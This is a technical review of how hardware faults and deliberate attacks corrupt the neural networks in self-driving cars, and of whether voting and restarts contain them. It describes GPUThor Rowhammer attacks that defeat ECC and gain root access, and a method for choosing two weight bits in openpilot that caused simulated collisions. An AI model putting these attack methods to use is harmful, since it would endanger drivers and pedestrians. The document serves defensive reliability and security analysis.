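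A triple flip can leave a module compromised (C). As in the small eight-bit code, the hardware treats it as a single flip and changes a bit that was correct, so the program continues with four wrong bits.

The detected double flips also count against the assumption by Zhao and colleagues that such flips corrupt weights silently.

The A6000 measurements can also be set beside the 1523 seconds that Wen and colleagues assume for the move from healthy to compromised:

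| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Root access on the A6000, ECC off | 1.1 minutes |
| Compromise of a healthy module in the threat model | 25 minutes on average |
| Detected double flip on the A6000, ECC on | about 1 hour on average |
| Silent triple flip on the A6000, ECC on | one in about 4 days |

An attacker who already has a program on the card needs much less than 25 minutes to flip a bit without ECC, but much more than that to cause silent corruption with ECC on. The four-day figure comes from a single event, so the true average could easily be several times longer or shorter. The researchers estimate one detected error every 20 minutes for the weaker A5000, but they could not test this.

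How much an hourly module crash matters depends on how long the repair takes. With the half-second repair in the 2025 model, the modules would be unavailable 0.014% of the time. With a one-minute reboot, they would be unavailable 1.6% of the time, and with the 0.3 hours that Lin and colleagues used for resetting a cloud server, 22.7%. A car that makes a safe stop after every module crash would have to stop about once an hour.

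Repeated crashes also use up the card's spare memory rows. At the next reset after each detected double flip, the GPU replaces the affected row with one of the eight spares in its bank. On the A6000, the ninth error came within 18 hours. The card then marked the repair as failed, which makes the card eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. From then on, double flips in that bank could recur in the same place even after a reboot.

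### Ten milliseconds between detection and shutdown

After the hardware detects a double flip, programs already running on the GPU continue for up to 10 milliseconds before the module enters the non-operational state (N), and they can use the corrupted data during that time. This delay is shorter than the 33 milliseconds between camera frames in the Sony Honda car, so for a perception module it probably makes little difference to driving.

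It was long enough for an attack on the operating system. With the IOMMU off, the researchers used a corrupted page table to give their own program root access in less than a millisecond, and the program kept that access after the GPU stopped. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this. The single silent corruption was more powerful because nothing stopped the program afterwards, and the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. In both cases, finding a usable group of weak cells took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

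The three states describe the outcome poorly. The modules go from healthy to non-operational and back to healthy after the reset, even though the attacker now controls the computer that runs them.

A restart of one module has a similar weakness against Rowhammer. Loading a clean copy corrects the flipped weight but does not repair the weak memory cell. The address randomisation that Wen and colleagues rely on changes the addresses a program uses, but Rowhammer depends on where the data sit in the physical chip. Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver usually kept large blocks of data in the same physical place. Once the attacker knew the weak cells, the last stage of the GPUThor attack took 12 to 18 seconds without ECC. An attacker whose program survived the restart might therefore need far less than 25 minutes for the second compromise.

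### NVIDIA's advice before and after

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to switch on ECC. Many had reason not to, since ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory on the A6000 and can slow a neural network by up to 10%. AMD gave similar advice for its GDDR6 cards. AMD's December bulletin, *GPUHammer* (2025), says that ECC will either fix or report the corruption. That was true of every flip in the GPUHammer tests, but a triple flip can go uncorrected and unreported.

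NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026). OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, summarises the notice for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defence. It also advises operators to use the IOMMU to isolate the card from main memory, and to watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows. A driver update cannot fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware.

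Monitoring corrected errors could be particularly useful in a car. Radiation rarely flips bits, whereas GPUThor flipped about 1,500 an hour on the A6000 with the most effective data in memory. A sudden rise in corrections would therefore reveal an attack while the modules were still healthy, without anyone needing to know the correct output for each camera frame. This method is imperfect because the card's error counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, and a silent triple flip looks like a successful correction.

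### Workstation cards and car computers

All these attacks require the attacker's own program to run on the GPU. Anyone can rent that access in a cloud service, but in a car the attacker first has to break in through something like the infotainment unit or an update. An attacker who gains root access on the way has easier methods than Rowhammer. Rowhammer is more useful to someone who controls only one restricted program on the driving computer, such as a single perception module, and wants to reach the others. If that worked, the isolation between modules that the threat model depends on would fail even if the operating system had no software flaw.

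The cards are also different from car hardware, and even similar cards behaved differently. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on one gigabyte of memory in each of several other GPUs, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090, and found no flips. These GPUs may have better defences or need a more elaborate attack. Temperature may also matter. Lin and colleagues mention it as one possible reason why an RTX 3080 showed no flips in 2025, and a parked car in summer is much hotter than an air-conditioned server room.

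Many driving computers use LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones, although manufacturers also sell GDDR6 for cars. In tests that Lin and colleagues cite, LPDDR4 needed fewer than half as many activations as DDR4 or GDDR6 before the first flip. They also cite an attack on LPDDR memory in which the hammering program ran on the GPU inside an ARM chip. *GPUBreach* lists LPDDR5 as vulnerable but gives no flip rate for it.

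The attack through an ARM chip's own GPU targets hardware more like a car's than the attacks on workstation cards do. In NVIDIA's Tegra chips and the Sony Honda computer, the CPU also shares its memory with the part that runs the neural network. This could make the attack easier, because a program on the CPU might be able to hammer memory rows next to the network's weights without any access to the GPU. Whether it could in a particular car depends on how the operating system divides up the memory.

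NVIDIA's advice extends beyond workstations. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists Jetson among the products on which customers should enable ECC, and the 2026 notice also covers NVIDIA's combined processor-and-GPU chips. The advice is a precaution, not a report of bit-flips on those products.

If a car's memory has working ECC, as Jha and colleagues assume, the A6000 results suggest that Rowhammer would mainly crash modules and only occasionally corrupt them silently. Without ECC, silent corruption would be the normal result. The A6000 rates should not be applied to a car, since flips per gigabyte varied by a factor of five even among the four workstation cards.

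### Voltage and clock faults

An attacker with physical access can cause errors without Rowhammer. In a processor, each signal has to arrive before the next tick of the clock. A brief drop in voltage slows the signals, and an extra clock pulse leaves them less time. Either can make the chip store a wrong value or skip an instruction. Kühnapfel and colleagues used a voltage drop to make Tesla's computer accept their own software.

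These faults mostly affect whatever the chip is calculating. A fault while a network is running would typically corrupt the output for a single frame, and memory ECC would not detect it. To keep a module compromised, the attacker would have to repeat the fault continually or time it to corrupt the weights as they load. Some processors let privileged software change the voltage and clock speed, which could remove the need for physical access to the board, but an attacker with that privilege usually controls the operating system already.

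## When does a corrupted model make the car crash?

A corrupted model causes a collision only if its errors last long enough, or come at a bad enough moment, that the rest of the car cannot compensate. Random faults have rarely caused collisions in driving simulations. But in one driver-assistance system, flipping two bits that researchers had chosen in advance caused a collision in most runs.

### How the rest of the car absorbs an error

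Other parts of the driving system can compensate for a mistake by the perception module. Tracking software keeps a record of objects from earlier frames and predicts where they should be now, so a pedestrian stays in the car's records even if the detector misses them once. If the camera network misses a vehicle, lidar or radar may still detect it. The control software smooths sudden changes in steering and throttle. Many errors also cause no crash because there is nothing nearby to hit.

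Healthy detectors depend on this help too. Jha reports in *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* that, for common detectors, the longest 1% of detection gaps lasted at least 31 consecutive frames for pedestrians and 59 for vehicles.

An average error rate does not show whether mistakes come singly or in a row. Suppose the tracking software drops an object after five consecutive misses, which is half a second at ten cycles a second. If mistakes were independent and occurred at the rates Wen and colleagues measured on traffic signs, a healthy module would miss five times in a row about once in a million attempts, and a compromised module about once in 1,200. But a module that cannot recognise one particular cyclist would miss that cyclist all five times on every attempt, even if its average accuracy were excellent.

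Security researchers have found a similar gap between fooling a model and endangering a car. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on AI in driving systems, notes that fooling a camera detector up to 98% of the time may still not affect tracking. Only 25.4% of the studies it surveyed tested the whole system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested earlier attacks that hide objects from detectors, using a closed loop in which the car's movements change what its cameras see next. None of the attacks caused a collision or traffic violation, although redesigning them around the whole driving system made them considerably more effective. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found little research on why some attacks affect the model but not the rest of the system.

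The risk of a crash also depends on the kind of error. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) altered the information that perception sends to control in 9,661 simulated intersection crossings and compared these with 8,695 normal ones. Missing vehicles, blind areas, invented vehicles, delays and errors in direction all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Wrong distances brought the car closer to other traffic but did not significantly increase collisions.

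Whether an error matters can depend on when it occurs. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) defines a car's safety margin as the distance it can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop. In the paper's example, a car is accelerating on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second (121 km/h) when another driver cuts in, which reduces the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time.

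A small increase in speed can use up such a margin. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs 140 m to stop from 33.5 m/s, and another 2 m if it is travelling 0.24 m/s faster.

### Random and targeted faults in industrial software

The 2019 study introduced DriveFI, a tool that injects faults into driving software and predicts which ones will be dangerous. The researchers tested NVIDIA's DriveAV on simulated motorways and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 in simulated cities.

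The researchers first made 2,400 runs with DriveAV, each with a random fault in the result of one GPU instruction. In 1.9% of the runs, the fault silently changed the steering, throttle or brake commands, and in 7.35% the software crashed or hung. No run ended in a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle ahead or drifting more than 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane. The true hazard rate could still be as high as about one in 800, because at that rate 2,400 runs would have about a 5% chance of producing no hazards.

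The faults were brief, and the software had usually recalculated its commands from a new frame before a fault could have much effect. Jha and colleagues assumed that ECC protected the memory, so they did not test flipped weights. Their result is therefore reassuring about radiation that disturbs a single calculation, but less so about lasting errors in the weights.

To study longer faults, they corrupted the outputs of software modules for 10 to 100 consecutive frames. Random values caused no hazards, although the Apollo car strayed up to 0.70 metres from the lane centre, compared with 0.34 metres normally. Fixing the throttle at its maximum was more dangerous. In one DriveAV run, the car sped up for 30 frames (four seconds) and then braked enough to recover. In an Apollo run with a fault of the same length, the car did not have enough time to stop.

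DriveFI then searched for single-frame faults that would cause a hazard. It considered 41 types of fault, such as deleting an obstacle or doubling a measured speed, and each Apollo scenario had 2,400 frames. Testing all 98,400 combinations for one scenario would have taken 615 days, so it used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how a change in one variable affects the others, to predict which faults would remove the safety margin.

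The search covered three scenarios in four hours and selected 561 faults. Simulating them took another 54 hours and confirmed 460 as hazards, 95% of them collisions with a pedestrian. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames. Many of these frames came when the software first registered the pedestrian or when the car began to brake. One scenario had no dangerous frames because no other vehicle was in the car's lane.

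To cause a crash, radiation would have to strike during one of these rare frames and also produce a sufficiently harmful wrong value. An attacker who controlled the outputs could wait for such a frame. However, DriveFI wrote the wrong values directly into the outputs, so these results do not show that a bit-flip in a network could produce those values.

### Two flipped bits in openpilot

Zhao and colleagues tested that connection by flipping bits in the weights of Supercombo, the main neural network in openpilot. Supercombo estimates the positions of lanes and of the vehicle ahead, and also predicts the path that the car should follow. The researchers chose two bits for each fault in three steps:

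1. They multiplied each weight by its gradient, squared the result and kept the 100 weights with the highest scores.
2. They flipped bits in the upper half of these 32-bit weights, one at a time, and measured how far each flip moved the predicted path in the direction they wanted. They kept the most effective flip and repeated the search for a second one.
3. During the simulation, they introduced the flips at a dangerous moment. For unwanted acceleration, this was when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead and was less than about 2.5 seconds behind it. For unwanted steering, it was when the car was near the edge of its lane and above a set speed.

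The simulations ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that Wen and colleagues also used to test voting. The car started at 35 mph (56 km/h), 50 metres behind another vehicle, and drove for up to 60 seconds. There were four scenarios: the road curved, the vehicle ahead slowed to 20 mph, the vehicle ahead stopped, or another vehicle cut in. The researchers tested five types of fault 20 times in each scenario, for a total of 400 runs.

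The table compares their method with simpler ones. Every method flipped two bits:

| Bits flipped | Moment of the flips | Forward collisions | Side collisions | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | random | 0% | 0% | none |
| Random | dangerous | 0% | 0% | none |
| In the 20 most important weights | random | 3.0% | 0% | 8.9 s |
| In the 20 most important weights | dangerous | 1.5% | 0% | 4.4 s |
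| Chosen for their effect | random | 21.5% | 59.0% | 6.9 s |
| Chosen for their effect | dangerous | 24.5% | 61.0% | 5.1 s |

Choosing which bits to flip mattered far more than choosing when to flip them, which raised the total collision rate only from 80.5% to 85.5%. However, the "random" moments all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead, so they were not typical of driving. Timing also matters less for a flipped weight than for DriveFI's single-frame faults, because the weight is still wrong when a dangerous moment arrives.

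The results with the chosen bits and dangerous moments varied by type of fault:

| Intended effect of the flips | Forward collisions | Side collisions | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 43.75% | 0% | 5.3 s |
| Steer left | 12.5% | 85.0% | 2.9 s |
| Steer right | 0% | 87.5% | 2.9 s |
| Accelerate and steer left | 41.25% | 57.5% | 7.3 s |
| Accelerate and steer right | 25.0% | 75.0% | 7.0 s |

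Steering faults were the most dangerous and left the least time to react. When bit-flips were meant to steer the car right, it left its lane after an average of 1.3 seconds. openpilot requires a human driver to supervise it, but the researchers do not describe a simulated driver who could take over, so an attentive driver might have prevented some of these collisions.

The lack of collisions after random flips is weak evidence that radiation would rarely cause a collision by flipping bits. Zhao and colleagues write that they selected the random bits from all the weights, but also that all the simpler methods flipped sign bits. If that included the random method, they never tested the top exponent bit, which usually does the most damage when flipped. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the image classifier VGG16 implies that two random flips would seriously damage the network about 2.6% of the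 time, or in about ten of 400 runs.

The results show that two well-chosen flips can be enough for an attacker, even without precise timing. The attacker still needs a copy of the weights to find the bits and a way to change them in the car's memory, such as Rowhammer.

These experiments used openpilot 0.8.9, an old version. The researchers repeated part of the test on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network with 16-bit weights. Bit-flips meant to cause acceleration led to forward collisions in 11 of 40 runs (27.5%) and to no side collisions. They did not try steering flips on this version, so the lack of side collisions does not show that it is safer. All the evidence comes from simulation, and nobody has shown the same result in a real car.

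### Perception compared with planning and control

A fault in the perception module has to pass through planning and control before it affects the wheels, so later modules are usually more sensitive to a single fault. In *VAP*, Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024) injected bit-flips into Autoware and measured how often they changed the final output. In three small programs at the control end, 20.3%, 70.8% and 80.2% of bit-flips changed it. The percentages were lower in perception programs because they process large amounts of partly redundant data.

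In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) found the same order when they ran driving software on an NVIDIA Jetson computer connected to a simulator. Bit-flips in perception reduced the share of successful trips the least, and bit-flips in control reduced it the most.

Perception could still cause more of the wrong commands, because it runs for much longer. In the system that Wan and colleagues tested, perception took 58 milliseconds per cycle and control took 2. If faults occurred in proportion to running time, there would be 29 in perception for every one in control. Even if 80% of the control faults changed the output, perception would cause more wrong commands if 3% of its faults did the same. This is only a rough comparison, since the modules may run on different chips with different fault rates.

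Both studies flipped bits in the processor's calculations rather than in stored weights. Their results therefore mostly cover brief errors, which the next frame can correct, and provide little evidence about a module that stays in the compromised state (C). The openpilot results do not contradict them, because Zhao and colleagues used lasting flips and chose them for their effect. Supercombo also does part of the planning, so fewer later steps could correct a wrong path from the network.

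### Silent faults and the fallback system

Jha and colleagues worry most about silent faults because these faults do not trigger the car's fallback system. In Apollo, for example, a monitor alerts a "Guardian" module when another module fails, and Guardian then selects an action to prevent an accident.

In 2022, researchers injected faults into a camera-based driving program in the CARLA simulator in three dangerous scenarios: the vehicle ahead braked hard, another vehicle cut in, or two vehicles collided in front of the car. A transient fault corrupted one instruction once, and a permanent fault corrupted every use of one type of instruction.

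| Fault | Runs | Crashes and hangs | Accidents | More than 2 m off the normal path, without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, transient | 1,500 | 125 | 2 | 4 |
| GPU, permanent | 1,539 | 247 | 17 | 14 |
| CPU, transient | 1,068 | 440 | 0 | 0 |
| CPU, permanent | 1,179 | 860 | 0 | 0 |

CPU faults caused no accidents because this program used the CPU mainly to load and set up the network. In a system that runs tracking, planning and control on the CPU, some CPU faults would probably be silent too.

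The comparison between silent faults and software crashes depends on the fallback, which the researchers assumed would work and did not test. The injected faults caused 1,672 software crashes and hangs, while silent faults led to 19 accidents. If the fallback failed after 1.1% of the crashes and hangs, and each failure led to an accident, stopped software would cause as many accidents as silent faults. That percentage depends on the mix of injected faults, which does not match the mix that radiation would cause. Even so, the fallback has to be very reliable before one can treat software crashes as harmless.

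To detect silent faults, Jha and colleagues built DiverseAV, which runs two copies of the driving program and gives them alternate camera frames. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so the two copies should produce similar commands. A large difference suggests that one copy is faulty. They compared this with two other methods:

| Method | Share of alarms that were for dangerous faults | Share of dangerous faults detected |
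|---|---|---|
| DiverseAV | 87% | 87% |
| Two full copies, each receiving every frame | 18% | 84% |
| One copy, checked for sudden changes in its commands | 17% | 52% |

The method that gives both copies every frame raised many alarms for faults that did not affect safety, and each of those alarms would have stopped the car unnecessarily. DiverseAV raised no alarms in runs without faults. It usually gave well over a second of warning, which is longer than the reaction times cited in the DiverseAV paper, 0.82 seconds for human drivers and 0.85 for automated vehicles.

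DiverseAV needs twice the memory of a single copy but little extra computing power. It should also detect a harmful flipped weight if only one copy has it, although the researchers did not test this. An attacker who corrupted both copies in the same way could avoid detection.

### When a stopped module is dangerous too

In a car with a reliable fallback, a module in the compromised state (C) is more dangerous than one in the non-operational state (N). The fallback can respond as soon as a module stops, but the car may keep acting on a compromised module's wrong outputs until it crashes. Most random bit-flips have little effect on driving, so not every compromise is serious.

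The fallback also has to keep working after the fault that stopped the module. Wan and colleagues report that Tesla's self-driving chip has two complete copies of the processing circuits, so one can take over if the other fails. A second copy of the software on the same GPU would not be enough after a double bit-flip from Rowhammer, because NVIDIA's driver then stops every program on the card.

Without a fallback, the danger depends mainly on the car's speed and the length of the restart. The table shows how far a car travels without perception if nothing slows it down:

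| Time without perception | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, the repair time in the 2025 model | 7 m | 14 m |
| 4 s, the longest start-up time reported for Apollo | 56 m | 111 m |
| 1 minute, roughly a Linux reboot | 833 m | 1,667 m |

Even a half-second delay before braking can cause a crash. In the motorway example from 2019, it would add about 17 metres to the stopping distance. That fits within the original margin of 20 metres, but not within the 2 metres left after the other driver cuts in.

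Tracking can bridge a missing frame or two, but some manoeuvres tolerate gaps much better than others. Yuan and Kurdahi give the share of successful trips when a ten-frame-per-second camera system loses frames:

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Taking a sharp bend | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

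A stopped module can also cause wrong answers if the planning software keeps using the last list of objects without checking how old it is. Nascimento and colleagues tested delays of only about 0.29 and 0.58 seconds, during which a vehicle crossing at 54 km/h moves roughly 4 or 9 metres.

Some recovery methods create delays even when nothing has failed. Wan and colleagues tested one that regularly saves the state of the software so it can resume after a fault. The method raised the average computing time from 164 to 610 milliseconds. At 20 km/h, the car had to detect an obstacle at least 7.56 metres away to avoid it, up from 5 metres.

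If a car has no fallback, an attacker may do better by crashing the perception module than by corrupting it. Crashing the module requires no search for particular bits. At 100 km/h, the car would travel 1.7 kilometres without perception during a one-minute reboot unless something else stopped it. That is far more dangerous than a typical random bit-flip.

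## Do voting and scheduled restarts contain a compromised module?

In a driving simulator, voting among three object detectors prevented every crash when researchers had corrupted one detector, but the car crashed in more than half of the runs when they had corrupted two. Scheduled restarts are meant to repair a compromised module before a second one is compromised, and they worked in a later simulation. Both defences are much weaker if one flaw affects all the modules or if the attacker can quickly repeat the attack.

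### What the voter does with three, two or one answers

The voter compares the outputs of all modules that are still answering. It cannot tell a healthy module from a compromised one, so both have an equal vote. Wen and colleagues set these rules in 2025:

- **Three modules answering:** the voter accepts an output that at least two of them give.
- **Two modules answering:** both must agree, or the voter skips the decision.
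- **One module answering:** the voter accepts its output unchecked.

Two traffic-sign networks agree if they output the same sign label. Object detectors rarely draw exactly the same box around a car, so the voter needs a tolerance. In their 2024 simulations, Wen and colleagues required the same label and an overlap above 0.8, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and the same height, they can be offset sideways by up to 11 pixels and still agree. For a distant car 20 pixels wide, the limit is 2 pixels.

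When the voter skips a decision, the simulated car keeps its current speed and steering. The 2025 paper notes that safety-critical systems usually limit the number of consecutive skips, but its own rules set no limit.

Three modules can also give three different answers, so a majority vote produces no result. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) proposes instead adding up the networks' confidence in each sign, with more weight for networks whose typical mistakes are less dangerous. The paper reports that this made a three-network system more accurate and safer against adversarial images.

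Voting by summed confidence could be risky if an attacker controls a module, because the attacker also controls its confidence scores. Suppose three networks classify a 20 km/h sign. Two healthy ones each give 60% to "20" and 40% to "70", while a compromised one gives 100% to "70". Summed with equal weights, "70" wins by 1.8 to 1.2, whereas a simple majority vote would choose "20".

### Reactive and scheduled restarts

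A reactive restart repairs a module that has stopped answering (N) but does nothing about a compromised module (C) that keeps answering.

A scheduled restart happens at fixed intervals, whether or not there is any sign of trouble. In the 2025 Petri net, the mechanism picks one running module at random every 300 seconds and reloads it, which takes half a second on average. If one of three modules is compromised, each restart has a one-in-three chance of picking it, so reaching it takes three restarts on average. Reactive restarts take priority, and the mechanism restarts only one module at a time so the others can keep working.

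### One corrupted detector, then two

For the 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues drove a car along a single-lane route in CARLA behind another vehicle. They used three sizes of the object detector YOLOv5. To create compromised versions, they used a tool called PyTorchFI to put random values between −100 and 300 into a randomly chosen layer. They ran each combination of models ten times. The table adds up the results for combinations with the same number of healthy and corrupted models:

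| Models in the car | Runs with a crash | Average frame of first collision |
|---|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 of 30 | none |
| One corrupted | 27 of 30 | 89 to 119 |
| Two healthy | 0 of 10 | none |
| One healthy, one corrupted | 13 of 20 | 64 to 66 |
| Two corrupted | 9 of 10 | 64 |
| Three healthy | 0 of 10 | none |
| Two healthy, one corrupted | 0 of 20 | none |
| One healthy, two corrupted | 12 of 20 | 272 to 335 |
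| Three corrupted | 8 of 10 | 187 |

When each corrupted model drove the car alone, the car crashed in nine of ten runs. When a corrupted model ran alongside two healthy ones, the car never crashed. With two corrupted models and one healthy one, it crashed in five of ten runs in one combination and seven of ten in the other. Machida (2025), a co-author of the study, concludes in a talk that a three-model system tolerates at most one compromised model and needs a way to recover when more are compromised.

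The twenty crash-free runs are encouraging but not conclusive. Even if one run in seven crashed on average, twenty runs would all be crash-free about 5% of the time. Each car in the test also had only two different networks, because the corrupted model was always a copy of one of the two healthy ones.

The results for two models show that a skipped decision can be dangerous. The car was already moving at the start, close behind another vehicle. When the healthy and corrupted models disagreed, the voter gave no output, so the car kept its speed and ran into the vehicle ahead. A car with only the healthy model would not have crashed. Cars with both models crashed less often than cars with only a corrupted model, but their crashes happened sooner.

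Random damage probably also understates how dangerous two corrupted models would be in an attack. Two randomly damaged detectors will seldom report the same false object in the same place, so they often fail to form a majority, but an attacker who controlled both could make their outputs match.

### Restarts every three seconds

In 2025, Wen and colleagues let the models change state while the car was driving. They ran each of eight routes on four CARLA maps five times with scheduled restarts and five times without. Each run lasted about 30 seconds and began with three healthy models. The mean time to compromise was 8 seconds, and a compromised model stopped working after another 16 seconds on average.

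The car crashed in 33 of 40 runs without scheduled restarts and in none of 40 runs with a restart every 3 seconds. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but a true crash rate of 7% per run with restarts would still produce 40 crash-free runs about one time in 20.

The 8 seconds and the 1523 seconds both come from the study by Oboril and colleagues, which gave about 0.4 hours between collisions and used 1.4 hours of recordings. The same proportion of a 30-second run is about 8.6 seconds. This scaling makes the runs short enough to simulate, but the length of a recording does not affect how quickly an attacker can compromise a car.

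The simulated restarts also relied on information that a real car might lack. The mechanism gave compromised models priority with a probability of two thirds, so it needed only 1.5 restarts on average to reach a single compromised model, instead of three with a random choice. A real system would first have to identify the compromised model. The voter could estimate this by counting how often each model loses the vote, but the researchers did not test such a method. Wen's *Enhancing System Reliability via Multi-Version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation* says that the code and data are public, so others could repeat the test with random restarts.

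The researchers then varied the interval on one route:

| Time between scheduled restarts | Runs with a crash | Average frame of first collision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0 of 5 | none |
| 5 s | 1 of 5 | 526 |
| 7 s | 2 of 5 | 246 |
| 9 s | 3 of 5 | 270 |
| No scheduled restarts | 4 of 5 | 299 |

The trend is expected, but five runs per interval are too few to measure it well. Wen and colleagues also write that scheduled restarts delay the first collision. On this route, the only evidence for that claim is the single crash with 5-second restarts. With intervals of 7 and 9 seconds, the first collisions came slightly earlier than without scheduled restarts.

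A very short interval also increases the share of time that a model is unavailable. If a restart takes half a second and begins every 3 seconds, one of the three models is missing about 17% of the time. At the 300-second interval in the Petri net, the share is only 0.17%.

### Where the error rates come from

The reliability calculation in the 2025 paper uses three traffic-sign networks, AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet. To corrupt each one, Wen and colleagues replaced a weight in its first layer with a random value between −10 and 30. The accuracy on 12,630 test images changed as follows:

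| Network | Healthy | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.0% | 75.5% |
| ResNet50 | 92.1% | 77.2% |
| LeNet | 93.0% | 75.1% |

The error rates p (0.0629) and p′ (0.2404) are averages from these networks. The researchers chose a different random seed for each network (5, 183 and 34) so that the corrupted versions would have "similar (reduced) accuracy". Because p′ is based on three selected faults, it can't be used to estimate the effect of a typical bit-flip.

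A third number, α, measures how often different networks make the same mistakes. For each pair of networks, it is the number of images both misread divided by the larger of their two error counts. The average was 0.370. If α were 1, the networks would all fail on the same images and voting would be useless.

An early copy of the paper gives α as 0.444, and a later copy gives 0.370. Both contain the same reliability results, which only 0.370 reproduces.

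### Rebuilding the figure for three modules

The published reliabilities are:

| System | Reactive restarts only | With a scheduled restart every 300 s |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two modules | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three modules | 0.903 | 0.953 |

The figure of 0.903 is easy to rebuild. In the Petri net, the mean time to the next compromise is 1523 seconds, and so is the mean time to the next crash of a compromised module. A repair takes half a second. The three-module system therefore spends almost exactly a quarter of its time in each of four states: (3,0,0), (2,1,0), (1,2,0) and (0,3,0). Averaging the paper's reliabilities for these states gives

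(0.9886 + 0.8815 + 0.8159 + 0.9267) / 4 = 0.903.

The equal shares depend on a hidden assumption that the first compromise comes no sooner with three modules than with one. The Petri net has a single timer for all the healthy modules, so the first compromise takes 1523 seconds on average however many there are. This fits an attacker who works on one module at a time, but not radiation, which can hit any of the three modules and should cause the first compromise after about 508 seconds on average.

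If each module had its own timers for compromise and crash, the system would spend an eighth of its time with all three healthy, three eighths with one compromised, three eighths with two and an eighth with all three. The paper's reliabilities would then give an overall reliability of 0.876 instead of 0.903.

### Why two modules score higher than three

The paper counts a two-module system's output as unreliable only if both modules are wrong. If they disagree, the voter skips the decision, which counts as safe in the calculation. A three-module system fails under the same rules whenever any two modules are wrong, which happens more often.

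Under the paper's assumptions, the two-module system without scheduled restarts answers correctly 75.3% of the time, skips 19.1% of the time and answers wrongly 5.6% of the time. Its published reliability of 0.944 counts both correct answers and skips, so a voter that never answered would get a perfect score. A single module answers correctly 84.8% of the time.

According to the later copy of the paper, two modules lose their advantage if skipping is unsafe. The 2024 simulations had already produced such a case. The reliability functions give 0.944 for a healthy and a compromised module together, slightly above the 0.937 for a healthy module alone, yet the simulated car crashed in 13 of 20 runs with the pair and in none of 30 with the single healthy module. The two papers used different networks and injected faults, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the contrast shows that the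 benefit of a second module depends heavily on what the car does after a skip.

### An extra factor in the formulas

The paper's reliability figures for the four states oddly place three compromised modules (0.927) above two healthy modules with one compromised (0.882). In the driving simulations, the vehicle crashed in eight of ten runs with three compromised modules, and in none of twenty with two healthy and one compromised.

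The formulas explain the discrepancy. The paper's Equation 1, which it takes from earlier work by Ege and colleagues, gives the failure probability of three modules with the same error rate as

F = 3αp(1 − α) + α²p.

The function that the paper uses for three healthy modules is instead

F = [3αp(1 − α) + α²] × p.

The last p now multiplies the whole expression, although the first term already contains a p. The function for three compromised modules has the same extra factor, with p′ in place of p. Both copies of the paper contain these functions.

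Equation 1 gives the correct result when the modules' errors are unrelated, but the paper's function does not. In that case α equals p, because a second module is no more likely than usual to fail on an image that the first one misread. Equation 1 then becomes 3p²(1 − p) + p³, the standard formula for at least two independent errors among three, while the paper's function gives a smaller value. The paper's function also gives three compromised modules a reliability above the 0.854 that they would reach if their errors were completely unrelated, although the paper assumes that they share many errors.

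Using Equation 1 for these two states changes the results as follows. The right-hand column is a recalculation that does not appear in the paper.

| State | Published reliability | Recalculated with Equation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3,0,0) | 0.989 | 0.947 |
| (2,1,0) | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| (1,2,0) | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| (0,3,0) | 0.927 | 0.799 |
| Average | 0.903 | 0.861 |

The recalculated reliability falls with each additional compromised module. The recalculation also removes a strange result from the paper's parameter study. Wen and colleagues found that a three-module system without scheduled restarts became less reliable as the mean time to compromise rose from 100 to 1000 seconds, so slower attacks appeared to do more harm. They suggested this was because modules spend a long time compromised before they crash and are repaired. With the published functions, reliability falls from 0.920 to 0.895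 over this range because the system spends less time in the overrated state (0,3,0). With Equation 1, it rises from 0.800 to 0.836.

### How much voting and restarts add

The recalculation still depends on how often healthy and compromised modules make the same mistakes. The paper's functions for mixed states imply that a compromised module misreads about 89% of the images that a healthy one misreads. That seems high for a module with an overall error rate of 24%. In 2023, Mendonça and colleagues assumed instead that a compromised module's errors are unrelated to the other modules' errors. Under that assumption, the average for three modules rises from 0.861 to 0.920.

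The same method can approximate the effect of scheduled restarts. With one every 300 seconds, a three-module system has no compromised modules 70% of the time, one 25% of the time, two about 4% of the time and three 0.4% of the time. The published functions then give 0.954, close to the paper's 0.953. The last two rows of this table are recalculations:

| System and assumptions | Reactive restarts only | With a scheduled restart every 300 s |
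|---|---|---|
| One module, published | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Three modules, published | 0.903 | 0.953 |
| Three modules, Equation 1 | 0.861 | 0.925 |
| Three modules, Equation 1, unrelated errors in compromised modules | 0.920 | 0.948 |

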